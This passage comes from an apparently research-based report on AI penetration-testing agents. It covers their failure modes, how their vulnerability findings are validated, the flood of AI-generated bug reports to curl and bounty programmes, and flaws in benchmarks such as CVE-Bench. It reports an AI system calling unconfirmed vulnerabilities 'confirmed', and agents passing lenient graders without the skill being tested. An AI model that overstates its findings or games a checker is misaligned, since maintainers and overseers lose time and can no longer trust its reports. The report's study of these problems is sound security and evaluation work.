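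Task length makes a large difference. Deng and colleagues also ran VulnBot on GPT-4o, and it solved 39 per cent of their web challenges, which usually take one to three steps. That figure is the best of three attempts, but this can't explain most of the gap between 39 and 6 per cent.

### Tool failures and planning failures

Of Deng and colleagues' 200 failed runs, 42 per cent were tool failures, such as the missing tools and misread output described earlier. The other 58 per cent were planning failures, in which the agent had shown that it could use its tools. The most common planning failure was forgetting, which accounted for 18 per cent of the 200 failed runs. Typically, the agent found login details while exploring but had lost them by the time it needed them. In another 12 per cent, the agent completed individual steps but failed to connect them.

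Forgetting and poor planning combined in one PentestGPT run on a difficult practice machine. The agent extracted scrambled passwords from a database and tried to crack them. After 47 failed attempts, its history was so cluttered that it never went back to check the data's format, which pointed to an easier way in.

To reduce such failures, PentestGPT v2 estimates how difficult each line of attack is:

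D = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

All the values run from 0 to 1. H is the estimated distance to the goal compared with other lines of attack, E is the strength of the evidence, C is the share of the context window in use, and S is the success rate so far. Suppose the agent suspects the bookshop's `voucher` parameter on weak evidence (E = 0.3) and has failed three times (S = 0.2). The goal looks distant (H = 0.8), and the window is half full (C = 0.5). Then D = 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.71. The agent gathers more information before attacking if D is above 0.6, and attacks if D is below 0.3. It drops a line of attack if D stays above 0.8 after three attempts.

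With this estimate, the rate of planning failures fell from 58 to 27 per cent, while the rate of tool failures didn't change. But the formula doesn't account for why an attempt failed, so three failures caused by an expired session lower S just as three real ones do. On one practice machine, the agent gave up on an undocumented protocol after three attempts, because the formula doesn't distinguish an unfamiliar problem from a hopeless one.

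### Whether newer models have reduced the failures

Deng and colleagues ran four older systems (PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent and VulnBot) on several generations of models. Averaging their published results gives:

| Model | Web challenges solved | Practice machines taken over, of 13 | Network computers taken over, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 5.25 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 7.25 | 1 |
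| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 55% | 8.25 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning | 56% | 8.25 | 1.75 |

Newer models clearly helped on the short web challenges, where most failures involved tools. They also helped on the network, where most failures involved planning, though the older systems still never took over more than two of the five computers. Deng and colleagues describe the cause of planning failures as largely independent of the model, which is a little too strong given that the number of computers taken over rose from zero with newer models. They didn't classify failures separately for each model, so the effect on each type of failure is an inference from the scores.

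Their tests with GPT-5.2 are more direct evidence that both types remained. A plain agent with a command line solved 54 per cent of the web challenges and took over two of the network's computers, about the same as the average for the four older systems. The older systems' elaborate designs had mostly made up for weaknesses that the newer model no longer had. Better tools then raised the web score to 68 per cent but made no difference on the network. The difficulty estimate and the explicit record together raised the web score to 85 per cent and the number of computers taken over to four.

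This evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Deng also led the original PentestGPT work, and the paper on failure types shares several authors with PentestEval. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both date from late 2025, so the results don't cover models released in 2026.

The best configuration, PentestGPT v2 with Claude Opus 4.5, solved 91 per cent of the web challenges in the best of three trials and 89 per cent on average. Five of the nine challenges it missed required several linked steps. The other four were blind injections that needed long series of timed queries, a task that sqlmap automates without a language model.

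## Separating real findings from false ones

On a practice challenge, an attack has worked if the agent retrieves the flag. The bookshop has no flag, so someone has to decide whether a vulnerability the agent reports there is real. A false positive is a reported vulnerability that does not exist. Validation is an independent check that a reported vulnerability has the claimed effect.

### Why agents report flaws that do not exist

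An agent may mistake a plausible response for proof of SQL injection. Suppose it sends the always-true condition in the `author` parameter and gets back 40 books by different writers, as it would if the injection had worked. But the shop may also show its bestsellers whenever a search finds nothing. In that case, the database treated the whole input as an author's name and found no match, and a search for a nonsense word would have returned the same 40 books.

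The agent may also mistake harmless output for leaked data. The shop's error page might include a long reference code that helps staff find the fault in their logs, and the agent might report it as a stolen session token. The page might also repeat the customer's search words, so if the agent asks the database for the word "admin" and the word appears in the response, the shop may only have echoed the request.

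A model that judges its own findings also does so with a history already full of reasons to expect the flaw. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws, used it to examine the source code of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the output listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to its own notes, the system had rechecked every candidate against the code. Curl's security team spent several hours on the five and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes.

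Running the code might not have exposed those three errors, because documented behaviour can be reproducible. Whoever checks a finding also needs to know what the software is supposed to do.

### Validation step by step

Suppose the agent reports that `sort` is injectable. The validator first restates this as an observable effect, such as the one in the earlier price-order test, where the books should come back sorted by price. If the agent claims that an attacker could read other tables, the owner can plant a random string in a table that no page displays and check whether the agent can retrieve it.

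Next, the validator tries to reproduce the effect from a clean state by restoring a copy of the shop, logging in again and sending only the requests in the agent's report. An effect that came from a cached page or a record the agent had created should disappear. If the effect can't be reproduced, the flaw may still be real, because the agent may have left a necessary step out of its report, such as putting a book in the basket.

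The validator then sends a harmless control request, the same request with one change that should remove the effect. For `sort`, the control could be a meaningless word. If the books still come back in price order, that order is the shop's default and the result is not evidence of a flaw. In a timing test, the controls are ordinary requests sent between the delayed ones. For access-control flaws, the control can be a request from a different account. Jaswal and Baghel use a related check in AWE, which logs in and compares what it can access under different record identifiers.

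Finally, something other than the original agent decides whether the finding is real. A program is best when the rule can be fixed in advance, such as whether the response contains the planted string. Such purpose-built checks are among the four recurring features that He and colleagues list for agents that specialise in one area. If no such rule exists, as with the gift voucher that works twice, a second agent or a person can decide. A second agent should receive the claim, the requests and the responses, but not the first agent's reasoning. Two agents running on the same model may still make the same mistake.

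### Why false reports can outnumber true ones

Suppose an application has 1,000 parameters, of which 10 are vulnerable, and a test flags 90 per cent of the vulnerable ones and 5 per cent of the rest. The test produces 9 true reports (10 × 0.9) and about 50 false ones (990 × 0.05). Only 9 of about 59 reports, or 15 per cent, are correct, even though the test classifies 95 per cent of the parameters correctly.

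A second check that passes 95 per cent of true reports and 2 per cent of false ones would leave about 8.6 true reports and one false report, so 90 per cent of the remaining reports would be correct.

The result depends heavily on how common the flaws are. With the same two checks:

| Vulnerable parameters in 1,000 | Reports correct after the first test | Reports correct after both |
|---|---|---|
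| 100 | 67% | 99% |
| 10 | 15% | 90% |
| 1 | 2% | 46% |

An agent can therefore look accurate on practice software full of planted flaws but produce mostly false reports on a well-maintained application, even if its tests are equally good on both.

The calculation also assumes that the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If a caching fault caused 20 of the 50 false reports and causes the same errors in the second check, all 20 survive and only 29 per cent of the final reports are correct. Rerunning the original test would often have this weakness, which is why the clean state and the control request matter.

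### MAPTA's three agents

MAPTA, the general-purpose system that Jaswal and Baghel compared with AWE, has an agent dedicated to validation. This is one of three roles, all running on GPT-5, that David and Gervais (2025) describe in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*. The coordinator plans the test and writes the report. It can run commands itself or give a narrower task to a sandbox agent, which has a separate history. Sandbox agents working on the same job share a container (an isolated environment that MAPTA deletes afterwards), so each can use the files and login cookies the others have left.

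The validation agent receives a candidate attack, runs it, and returns a pass or fail with evidence, such as changed data or a command that ran on the server. This is better than letting the coordinator approve its own findings, but weaker than the procedure above. The validation agent works in the same container, so leftovers from earlier steps could help an attack succeed. It can also refine the attack before running it, in which case it is partly judging its own work.

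David and Gervais first tested MAPTA on XBOW's 104 public challenges, where it received an address and a short description but no source code. It solved 80 of them, or 76.9 per cent. They give these results by class of flaw:

| Class of flaw | Solved | Challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side request forgery | 3 | 3 |
| Misconfiguration | 3 | 3 |
| Exposure of sensitive data | 2 | 2 |
| Cryptographic flaws | 1 | 1 |
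| Template injection | 11 | 13 |
| SQL injection | 5 | 6 |
| Broken authorisation (access to other users' data or functions) | 24 | 29 |
| Command injection | 6 | 8 |
| Cross-site scripting | 13 | 23 |
| Broken authentication (flaws in login) | 1 | 3 |
| Blind SQL injection | 0 | 3 |

These figures add up to 69 solves on 94 challenges. That leaves 11 solves for the other ten challenges, so at least one figure must be wrong. The figures also differ from those in the comparison by Jaswal and Baghel, who credited MAPTA with all six ordinary SQL injection challenges and one of the three blind ones. If MAPTA's own paper is right, AWE solved two more blind SQL injection challenges than MAPTA, not one more.

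The validation agent was not used in this test. The coordinator worked alone, and retrieving the flag counted as proof, so the 76.9 per cent is the score of a single GPT-5 agent with a command line and Python. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) argues that MAPTA's score can't be credited to its design without a comparison to a plain agent on the same model.

The average attempt cost about $0.21. Successful attempts had a median cost of $0.07 and took a median of 96 seconds, while failed ones cost $0.36 and took 509 seconds. David and Gervais suggest giving up after about 40 tool calls, $0.30 or 300 seconds, though they recognise that hard challenges probably cause both the long runs and the failures. Forty calls is the 95th percentile for successful runs, so that limit would have lost about four of the 80 solves.

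The full system, including the validation agent, ran on local copies of ten popular open-source applications, this time with access to their source code. It reported 19 vulnerabilities in six of them and none in the other four, which included Grafana and Gitea. David and Gervais rated 14 as high or critical, including command injection, exposed secret keys and a flaw that let outsiders write files on the server. None of the examples they describe is SQL injection. On average, an assessment took 51 minutes and cost $3.67, or a little under $2 per reported vulnerability.

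David and Gervais say they had a working demonstration for every finding, but ten of the 19 were still awaiting a CVE decision when they wrote, and they don't say how many the applications' maintainers had accepted. They also don't report how many candidates the validation agent rejected, or how often it was wrong. The results show that MAPTA can produce serious-looking findings cheaply, but don't establish its false positive rate.

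### What false reports cost maintainers

When a reporter skips validation, the software's maintainers have to do it. Most of the first-hand evidence comes from bug bounty programmes, and much of it from curl. curl is written in C and isn't a web application, so its case is better evidence of the work needed to check a report than of how often a web-testing agent is wrong.

According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl was receiving about two security reports a week in July 2025. Each report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Only about 5 per cent of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine, so the team was spending roughly 30 to 240 hours for each real vulnerability. Some of its seven members might have had only three hours a week for curl.

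Stenberg could identify about 20 per cent of the reports as "AI slop", low-quality text produced by a language model. Many of the others were also poor, but he couldn't tell whether people or models had written them. He told Computer Weekly for *Vulnerability reports* that more than 15 per cent of reports had been valid in earlier years, and that checking whether a report was true now took longer. When he asked the people who had submitted reports a question, some passed it to a model and pasted in its answer.

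curl tried several remedies before it gave up on paying for reports. As LWN, a Linux news site, reported from one of Stenberg's talks, a form that asked reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting to it. Banned users could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. The project ended its bounty at the end of January 2026.

Other programmes had similar trouble. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false positives or low-quality AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Nextcloud, the file-sharing platform, paused its bounty in April for the same reason. Nextcloud is a web application, so it resembles the bookshop more than curl does. In October, Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions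 force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google had stopped accepting vulnerability reports for its open-source products after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers.

GitHub has kept its bug bounty programme open but moved the work of validation back to reporters, who must now submit a working proof of concept that shows a concrete effect on security (Help Net Security, *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, 2026). In the same article, Shubham Shah, an experienced researcher, complains that organisations take far longer to review legitimate reports, and he no longer expects to send his best work to some programmes.

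False reports can also prevent real ones from being submitted. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, based on the *Financial Times*, says that Apple capped the number of reports a researcher may submit, and that the Italian start-up Bynario then could not report a serious macOS flaw it had found with ChatGPT. The $200K figure is the high end of an estimate by Bynario's chief executive.

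### Valid reports found with AI

By April 2026, slop was no longer a problem for curl, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16 per cent were confirmed vulnerabilities, the same share as before the AI reports began. More of the rest identified real bugs. He judged from the wording that almost every reporter now used AI. Developers from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, though he called his poll unscientific.

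curl's own use of AI tools also produced results. Before the Mythos scan, three such tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more of the findings became CVEs. Even the Mythos scan, with its four rejected vulnerabilities, identified about twenty ordinary bugs with hardly any false positives among them.

The most serious example came in September, when an Anthropic researcher used the company's scanner to find one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time. Her report included a complete environment for reproducing the problem, and Stenberg says curl's developers confirmed it within hours.

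It is unclear why curl's reports improved while Google was still receiving so many bad ones. curl had stopped paying rewards, which may have driven away people who submitted guesses in the hope of getting one. But the models were also improving over the same months, and curl's figures don't show how much each change contributed. Even after the improvement, about five in six reports to curl did not describe a vulnerability.

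Better reports have not reduced the workload either. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg says that by May curl was getting more than one report a day, mostly long and detailed. In his weekly email of 18 May 2026, he mentions 18 in 24 hours, as many as curl had once received in two months. Duplicates add to the work, and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has complained that different people find the same flaws with the same tools. The Internet Bug Bounty, which funded rewards for several open-source projects, paused its payments. HackerOne, the platform behind it, said discoveries had outpaced the capacity to fix them, in a statement carried by Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

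curl has since decided that, from 26 October 2026, reporters must submit flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that more people can help to assess them. Stenberg describes many recent reports as strange combinations of options that a model has worked out and that nobody is likely to use. A reproducible demonstration doesn't help much with these, because the open question is whether the effect could ever harm anyone.

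### What validation cannot do

Validation removes false reports but cannot recover flaws that the first test missed. In the calculation above, the first test missed one of the ten vulnerable parameters, and the second check wrongly rejected an average of about 0.5 more. A stricter check can reject even more real flaws. If it passed 70 per cent of true reports and only 0.1 per cent of false ones, more than 99 per cent of the final reports would be correct, but they would omit nearly four of the ten flaws. A vendor could truthfully advertise almost no false positives, and the bookshop's owner would still not know how many flaws the tool had missed.

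David and Gervais acknowledge that their validation agent may reject a real flaw if the application isn't in the state the attack requires. A flaw in the bookshop's refund page might appear only for an order that is both paid and partly delivered, and a freshly restored copy may contain no such order. They also can't rule out false positives in business logic, where a sequence of actions that appears to bypass a rule may be what the owner intended. One remedy they propose is to place detectable markers throughout an application's workflows, so that a program can check for evidence of more kinds of attack.

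Proving that a flaw has an effect on a live system can cause harm. To prove that a flaw exposes customers' orders, an agent has to read at least one order, which discloses personal data if the customer is real. Timing tests can slow the shop for everyone. If the agent thinks a parameter lets outsiders delete books, it can prove this conclusively only by deleting one. For this reason, David and Gervais used only practice challenges and local copies.

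A planted record reduces the risk, because the agent can prove it has access to the database by reading that record instead of a customer's data. A flaw that changes or deletes data is safer to validate on a copy of the shop. The copy may have different settings or database permissions from the live shop, so the owner may have to fix the flaw without proof that it can be exploited there.

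## What benchmarks measure and what agents score

It is impossible to say what share of the bookshop's flaws an agent has found, because nobody knows how many there are. Benchmarks avoid this by using targets with known flaws and defining in advance what counts as exploiting them. Scores depend heavily on those choices. Published results for web testing range from about 10 to about 90 per cent, and differences between the tests account for much of that range.

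### From small puzzles to networks

The table lists the main kinds of test, from the least to the most like a real target:

| Kind of test | What the agent knows at the start | What counts as success | What the test lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CTF tasks | A description of the puzzle, often with files or hints | Submitting the flag | Users, defences and irrelevant pages |
| XBOW's 104 web challenges | An address and a short description | Submitting the flag | Users, defences and most irrelevant pages |
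| Reproduced CVEs | An address, a goal and sometimes a description of the flaw | A measurable effect on the application | Real users, defences and code written for a single owner |
| Ranges of several servers | One or more network addresses and a goal | Control of one or more machines | Real users and, in most ranges, defences |

Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks are cheap to run and easy to grade. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) notes that AI companies widely use one collection, Cybench, to test their models. Like most such collections, Cybench mixes web challenges with cryptography and other categories, so its total score doesn't measure web exploitation alone.

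XBOW's challenges are all web applications, and they are short, so an agent has few chances to get lost. The set no longer separates the best agents well. PentestGPT v2 missed only nine of the 104 challenges in its best configuration, so a perfect agent would score less than nine percentage points higher. Two strong agents whose scores differ by two points are only two challenges apart.

Tests built from CVEs use real software, with menus, settings and plugins unrelated to the flaw. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* explains that these tests usually measure whether an agent can trigger a particular vulnerability, without requiring it to then take over the machine.

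Ranges add other machines. *PACEbench* (2025) starts with 17 web vulnerabilities from public collections, at least four of them SQL injection, and tests each separately. Its harder scenarios add servers without a known flaw, attacks that must pass through one machine to reach another, and real firewalls. It still grades agents by the flags they capture, which it places in the database or the file system depending on the flaw.

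The bookshop has no clear place in this order because it is a large application that one business wrote for itself, and these tests don't normally include one. A CTF task also has custom code, but only a little, and its author wrote that code around a flaw. A reproduced CVE has a full-sized application, but thousands of other people run the same product, and its documentation, source code and past flaws are often public.

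### CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench, the set of 40 applications on which PenForge exploited 12 targets, is the best-documented test of agents on real web software. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) took its 40 vulnerabilities from entries that the US National Vulnerability Database published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. All are in free, open-source web applications and are rated critical, with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. Twelve are in content management software such as WordPress and its plugins, seven in AI tools and six in business software. The rest are in products such as online shops and a mail server.

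The researchers spent between 5 and 24 hours on each vulnerability, setting up the application and reproducing the attack, so every target has at least one known solution. An agent succeeds if it achieves any one of eight outcomes:

- making the site stop responding
- reading files on the server
- creating a file where users should not be able to
- changing data in the database
- reading a secret table in the database
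- logging in as the administrator
- raising the privileges of an ordinary account
- making the server send a request to a forbidden address

A grading program runs beside each application and checks for these effects. For example, it compares a database table with its earlier state and looks up when the administrator last logged in. Only 24 of the 40 applications have both a login page and a separate database, so some of these effects are impossible on the other 16. The rules forbid agents from attacking the grader or guessing passwords by brute force.

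In the zero-day setting, the agent receives the application's address and the list of outcomes. If the application has accounts, the agent also gets the administrator's username and an ordinary user's login details. The one-day setting adds the public description of the vulnerability. Even the zero-day setting therefore reveals that the application has a serious flaw, which the bookshop's owner could not tell an agent.

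Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, object that CVE-Bench tells agents too much. It does sometimes describe how to use an application, such as the format an uploaded file must have. But they seem to misread one of their examples, an instruction to upload a file to a certain address in a certain format, as a hint about the attack. According to CVE-Bench's own description, agents use that address to hand in stolen files for grading, so the instruction reveals nothing about the flaw.

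Zhu and colleagues tested Cy-Agent, AutoGPT and T-Agent, the three systems that Huang and colleagues later compared with PenForge. All three ran GPT-4o, with up to 30 steps per run and five runs per target. T-Agent's supervisor could call a specialist SQL injection agent with access to sqlmap.

The published abstract of the CVE-Bench paper, by Zhu and colleagues, gives a best result of 13 per cent without specifying the setting. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on security agents that revise themselves during a task, lists the best original scores as 8 per cent with one attempt and 10 per cent with five in the zero-day setting, and 7 and 12.5 per cent in the one-day setting. The 13 per cent figure is therefore 12.5 per cent rounded up, or five of 40 targets, when agents had a description of the flaw and five attempts at each target. An early version of the CVE-Bench paper is inconsistent. Its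 introduction gives 13 per cent for the one-day setting, but its results give 13 per cent for zero-day and 25 per cent for one-day.

Five successes on 40 targets is a rate of 12.5 per cent, but the sample is small. If the targets were a random sample of similar vulnerabilities, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 26 per cent.

The descriptions helped surprisingly little. According to the early version, AutoGPT did better without them because it looked for any weakness and sometimes found one that was easier to exploit than the one described. In a payroll system, for example, it got in through a flaw in the login form, while the CVE described a flaw on another page. Cy-Agent did worst, and it tended to search for other services on the server even though its instructions gave the web application's location.

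T-Agent's successes depended heavily on sqlmap, but the agent didn't always use it sensibly. In one run, sqlmap found an injectable parameter, but the supervisor then told the specialist to continue without sqlmap. The specialist made 12 failed attempts by hand before going back to sqlmap and extracting the data. A T-Agent run cost about $1.70, or about $21 per success at a single-attempt success rate of 8 per cent.

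### The grading fault

Some of the recorded successes were not real. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for tests of agents and applies it to CVE-Bench. The paper came from a larger team that included several of CVE-Bench's developers. The checklist's two central requirements are that an agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the skill the task is meant to test, and that the grader should record a success only if the agent has completed the task.

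CVE-Bench failed the second requirement on time-based SQL injection, the blind kind that relies on pauses. The grader counted an attack as a success if the pause command appeared anywhere in the database's log. But the log records the full text of a query, including parts the database can skip because they don't affect the result. If the bookshop's database finds no author with the requested name, it doesn't need to evaluate a second condition that must also be true, so a pause command in that condition never runs.

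An agent could therefore pass without learning anything from the database, and perhaps without even trying to. sqlmap's routine delay tests contain pause commands, so running the program against the right page could have been enough.

The other major fault was that agents could reach the forbidden address directly over the test network, when they were supposed to trick the application into sending a request there. The researchers noticed this when a GPT-4o agent kept succeeding on a task that should have been difficult.

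*CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes the repairs. For SQL injection, agents now have to extract data from a particular database column. This change affected nine tasks and lowered success rates by up to 32.5 per cent. The forbidden address now accepts requests only from the application, a change that affected three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10 per cent.

These percentages are hard to interpret. The checklist paper describes the overestimate as 33 per cent in absolute terms, meaning percentage points, but a score of 13 per cent cannot fall by 33 points. Nine tasks out of 40 can account for at most 22.5 points, and three tasks for at most 7.5. The figures must come from other runs or from a subset of the tasks, and neither the paper nor the announcement makes clear which. They show that the original grader could inflate a score badly, but subtracting them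 from the published 13 per cent would not give a corrected result.

Version 2.0 also fixed several smaller errors. In two tasks, the grader had counted a failed login as a success. In the payroll system, anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. An agent could therefore have passed that task by exploiting the official flaw or the easier one in the login form, or by opening the unprotected page.

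The checklist paper examined ten other popular benchmarks for agents and found problems similar to those in CVE-Bench. Seven had tasks that an agent could complete without the intended skill or could not complete at all, and seven had unreliable grading. In one customer service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks, because the correct response to an impossible request was to leave the records unchanged.

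Graders can also miss real successes. Huang and colleagues found that PenForge sometimes exploited a CVE differently from the method on record, which is a reason to accept several outcomes, as CVE-Bench does. However, CVE-Bench still counts an attack as a failure if its effect is not one of the eight it accepts. *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap* (Bulanek, 2026) reports that the grader crashed on several targets and the benchmark recorded the crashes as failed attacks. Bulanek runs a company that sells automated testing and was evaluating an agent at the time, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

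### From 13 to 90 per cent

Later results on CVE-Bench are much higher, but they come from different models, agents and versions of the test. *CyberEvolver* lists results as a record of progress under different protocols and warns against reading the list as a controlled ranking. One entry comes from the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model in February 2026.

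Another comes from *AXE* (2026), a system that checks whether a suspected flaw is exploitable. In its main setting, called "grey-box", the agent starts with a report of where the suspected flaw is but still has to attack the running application. A third-party results page, Wizwand's *Automated Vulnerability Exploitation on CVE-Bench zero-day vulnerabilities (test)*, lists scores for AXE with and without that information.

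| System | Model | What the agent had | Single attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best original agent, zero-day | GPT-4o | No description | 8% | 10% |
| Best original agent, one-day | GPT-4o | Public description | 7% | 12.5% |
| PenForge | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No description | 20.5% | 30% |
| AXE, black-box | GPT-4o | No location | 7.5% | 10% |
| AXE, grey-box | GPT-4o | Location of the flaw | 25% | 30% |
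| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.3-Codex | No description or source code | 90% | – |

OpenAI used version 1.0 of CVE-Bench, which still had the faulty graders, and ran 34 of the 40 tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 90 per cent is presumably an average over several runs, since 90 per cent of 34 is 30.6. If the model had failed all six omitted tasks, its score on the full set would have been 76.5 per cent.

The faulty graders matter more, because OpenAI's score could include passes that version 2.0 would reject. If both of the largest reported corrections applied in full, the score would fall by 42.5 points to 47.5 per cent. This rough, pessimistic estimate is still more than four times the best zero-day result from 2025, even though the GPT-4o agents had five attempts and the same lenient graders. Agents have almost certainly become much better at these tasks, although some of the improvement may come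 from information about the tasks in newer models' training data.

The table also shows why a score must be reported with the number of attempts. PenForge and AXE both scored 30 per cent, or 12 of 40 targets in five attempts. PenForge had no description of the flaw but ran on a newer model, while AXE ran on the older GPT-4o and was given the flaw's location. Because of these differences, the equal scores do not show that the two systems are equally good.

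### Nineteen models on 300 servers

In June 2026, Luo and colleagues reported that agents could take control of up to 69.3 per cent of the servers in the team's test. The team, from Fudan University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other Chinese research organisations, wanted agents to start with almost no information and have to tell a vulnerable service from safe ones.

The researchers chose 30 CVEs from 2015 to 2025 that allow remote code execution, meaning an attacker can run commands on the target. They built ten servers for each CVE. Five also ran one service without a known flaw, and the other five ran three such services. These decoys were current versions of common programs, such as databases, mail servers and web servers.

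Each agent received the server's network address, a statement that the test was authorised, and the goal of opening a command line on the server. It had two programs for identifying services, plus Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made exploits. A run ended when the agent had a working command line on the server or reached a limit of about 40 steps or 40 minutes. The agent had three attempts per server and needed to succeed only once.

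Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 69.3 per cent on the servers with one decoy and 68.7 per cent on those with three. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 68 and 66 per cent. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 12 and 10.7 per cent. All 19 models date from 2025 or earlier.

The extra decoys made little difference. Average success across the 19 models was about 39 per cent with one decoy and 36 per cent with three. Luo and colleagues state that success was about 7.3 per cent higher with one decoy, which is the relative difference. Three additional services are also a mild distraction compared with the thousands of pages on a large website.

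The number of servers also makes the result look more precise than it is. Each group of 150 servers contains the same 30 flaws five times, and an agent that can exploit a flaw on one server can probably exploit it on the others. The paper's confidence intervals are as wide as they would be for 150 independent targets, which is about 7 points either side of 69.3 per cent. With 30 independent targets, the margin would be more than twice as large.

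Of the study's 30 flaws, 13 are in web applications, frameworks or servers, including the content management systems Joomla and Drupal. Seven are in other kinds of software, such as file transfer, mail and remote login services. The remaining ten are mostly in databases and message systems that accept web requests but are not ordinary websites, so whether they count as web flaws depends on the definition. Luo and colleagues don't report results by type of software, so a separate web score can't be calculated from the 69.3 per cent.

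The agents also used a different skill from the one needed to test the bookshop's search box. They generally identified a product, looked it up in Metasploit and ran the matching exploit, so Metasploit served much the same purpose as the templates Yu and colleagues gave their agents.

Luo and colleagues attributed 46 per cent of failures to limitations of the tools, including flaws for which Metasploit had no exploit, and 42 per cent to misuse of the tools. Some agents searched Metasploit for an exact version number and found nothing, although searching for the product's name would have worked. Others scanned only part of the server and missed the vulnerable service. Agents also spent whole runs attacking a decoy.

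Models that scored higher on LiveBench, a test of general ability, tended to do better on the one-decoy servers. Across the 14 models with LiveBench scores, the correlation was 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This suggests that agents' scores will rise as general models improve, although Metasploit's contents will limit agents that rely on it.

### Scores that are not about the web

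Laboratories often report a single result for "cyber" ability, but many of the tests behind these results involve little or no web testing. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark from 2026, has 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in ordinary compiled programs, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the core of the Linux operating system. The agent starts with an input that triggers the vulnerability and has to turn it into a working attack. A high score would be cause for serious concern about those programs, but it would not show whether the agent could find the bookshop's `/old-search` page.

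Tests on whole machines are harder to classify. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a programming model, describes a test on ten machines from Hack The Box, a training platform. The agents received details of each machine, including the types of flaw and the steps to complete. None of the four models took full control of any machine, but they completed between 41 and 54 per cent of the steps on average.

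Such a machine may well have a website that gives an attacker a first foothold, but full control then requires other skills, such as gaining administrator rights on the operating system. An agent that is excellent at web testing but poor at everything else could therefore fail all ten machines. A good overall score might also come from the later steps, so judging an agent's web skills requires results for each step.

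Newer tests continue in this direction. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a benchmark that the testing company Irregular released in June 2026. It covers running code on a remote machine, raising privileges and reaching a restricted network. Axios also quotes a warning in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Harder general tests are a sensible response, but their headline scores are less likely to show how well an agent attacks web applications.

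### Public solutions in training data

A model's training data may include descriptions of a benchmark's targets, or even their solutions. This raises scores, because the agent can succeed by reproducing an attack it would not otherwise have discovered.

The original CVE-Bench results are fairly safe from this problem. *AXE* notes that GPT-4o's documented training cutoff is October 2023, seven months before the first of the 40 CVEs appeared. Models trained on later data lack this protection. By February 2026, the vulnerabilities had been public for more than 18 months, as had descriptions and patches for many of them, and CVE-Bench's code had been public for nearly a year. In the "zero-day" setting, the instructions omit the vulnerability's description, but a model could still have learned it in training.

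The first version of CVE-Bench also had fixed secrets, so a model that had seen the code could have submitted the right one without attacking anything. Version 2.0 generates new secrets when the test starts, and *PACEbench* also uses flags that change. Changing these values prevents an agent from submitting a memorized answer, but the agent can still remember the attack method.

Researchers can't easily detect memorised solutions afterwards. *Big Enough to Break Out* uses three practice machines with public walkthroughs and scores each step separately on two of them. It acknowledges that neither the scores nor a review of the agent's transcript can rule out memorisation, since an agent that remembers a walkthrough may take the same steps as one that works them out.

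Testing on newer vulnerabilities is more reliable. *CVE-Factory* (2026) describes a system of agents that automatically turns CVE entries into runnable tasks, which could let researchers keep adding flaws that appeared after a model's training ended. Even then, an agent's tools may be more up to date than its model. Luo and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro Preview exploited a flaw made public three months after the model's training data ended, because Metasploit already contained the exploit.

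### Repeated attempts

Counting the best of several attempts raises a score, but on CVE-Bench, allowing five attempts increased the best original zero-day result only from 8 to 10 per cent.

Luo and colleagues report only whether an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. Gemini's 69.3 per cent means it succeeded on 104 of 150 servers. It made up to 450 attempts, of which between 104 and 312 succeeded, so its single-attempt rate was between 23 and 69 per cent. The rate is more likely to be near 69 per cent if the same flaws were easy to exploit every time, and near 23 per cent if success depended on luck.

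Luck can play a large part in an agent's score. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs against one unchanging target. GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different strategies in 100 runs, while a small Gemini model followed 48.

### Source code and location

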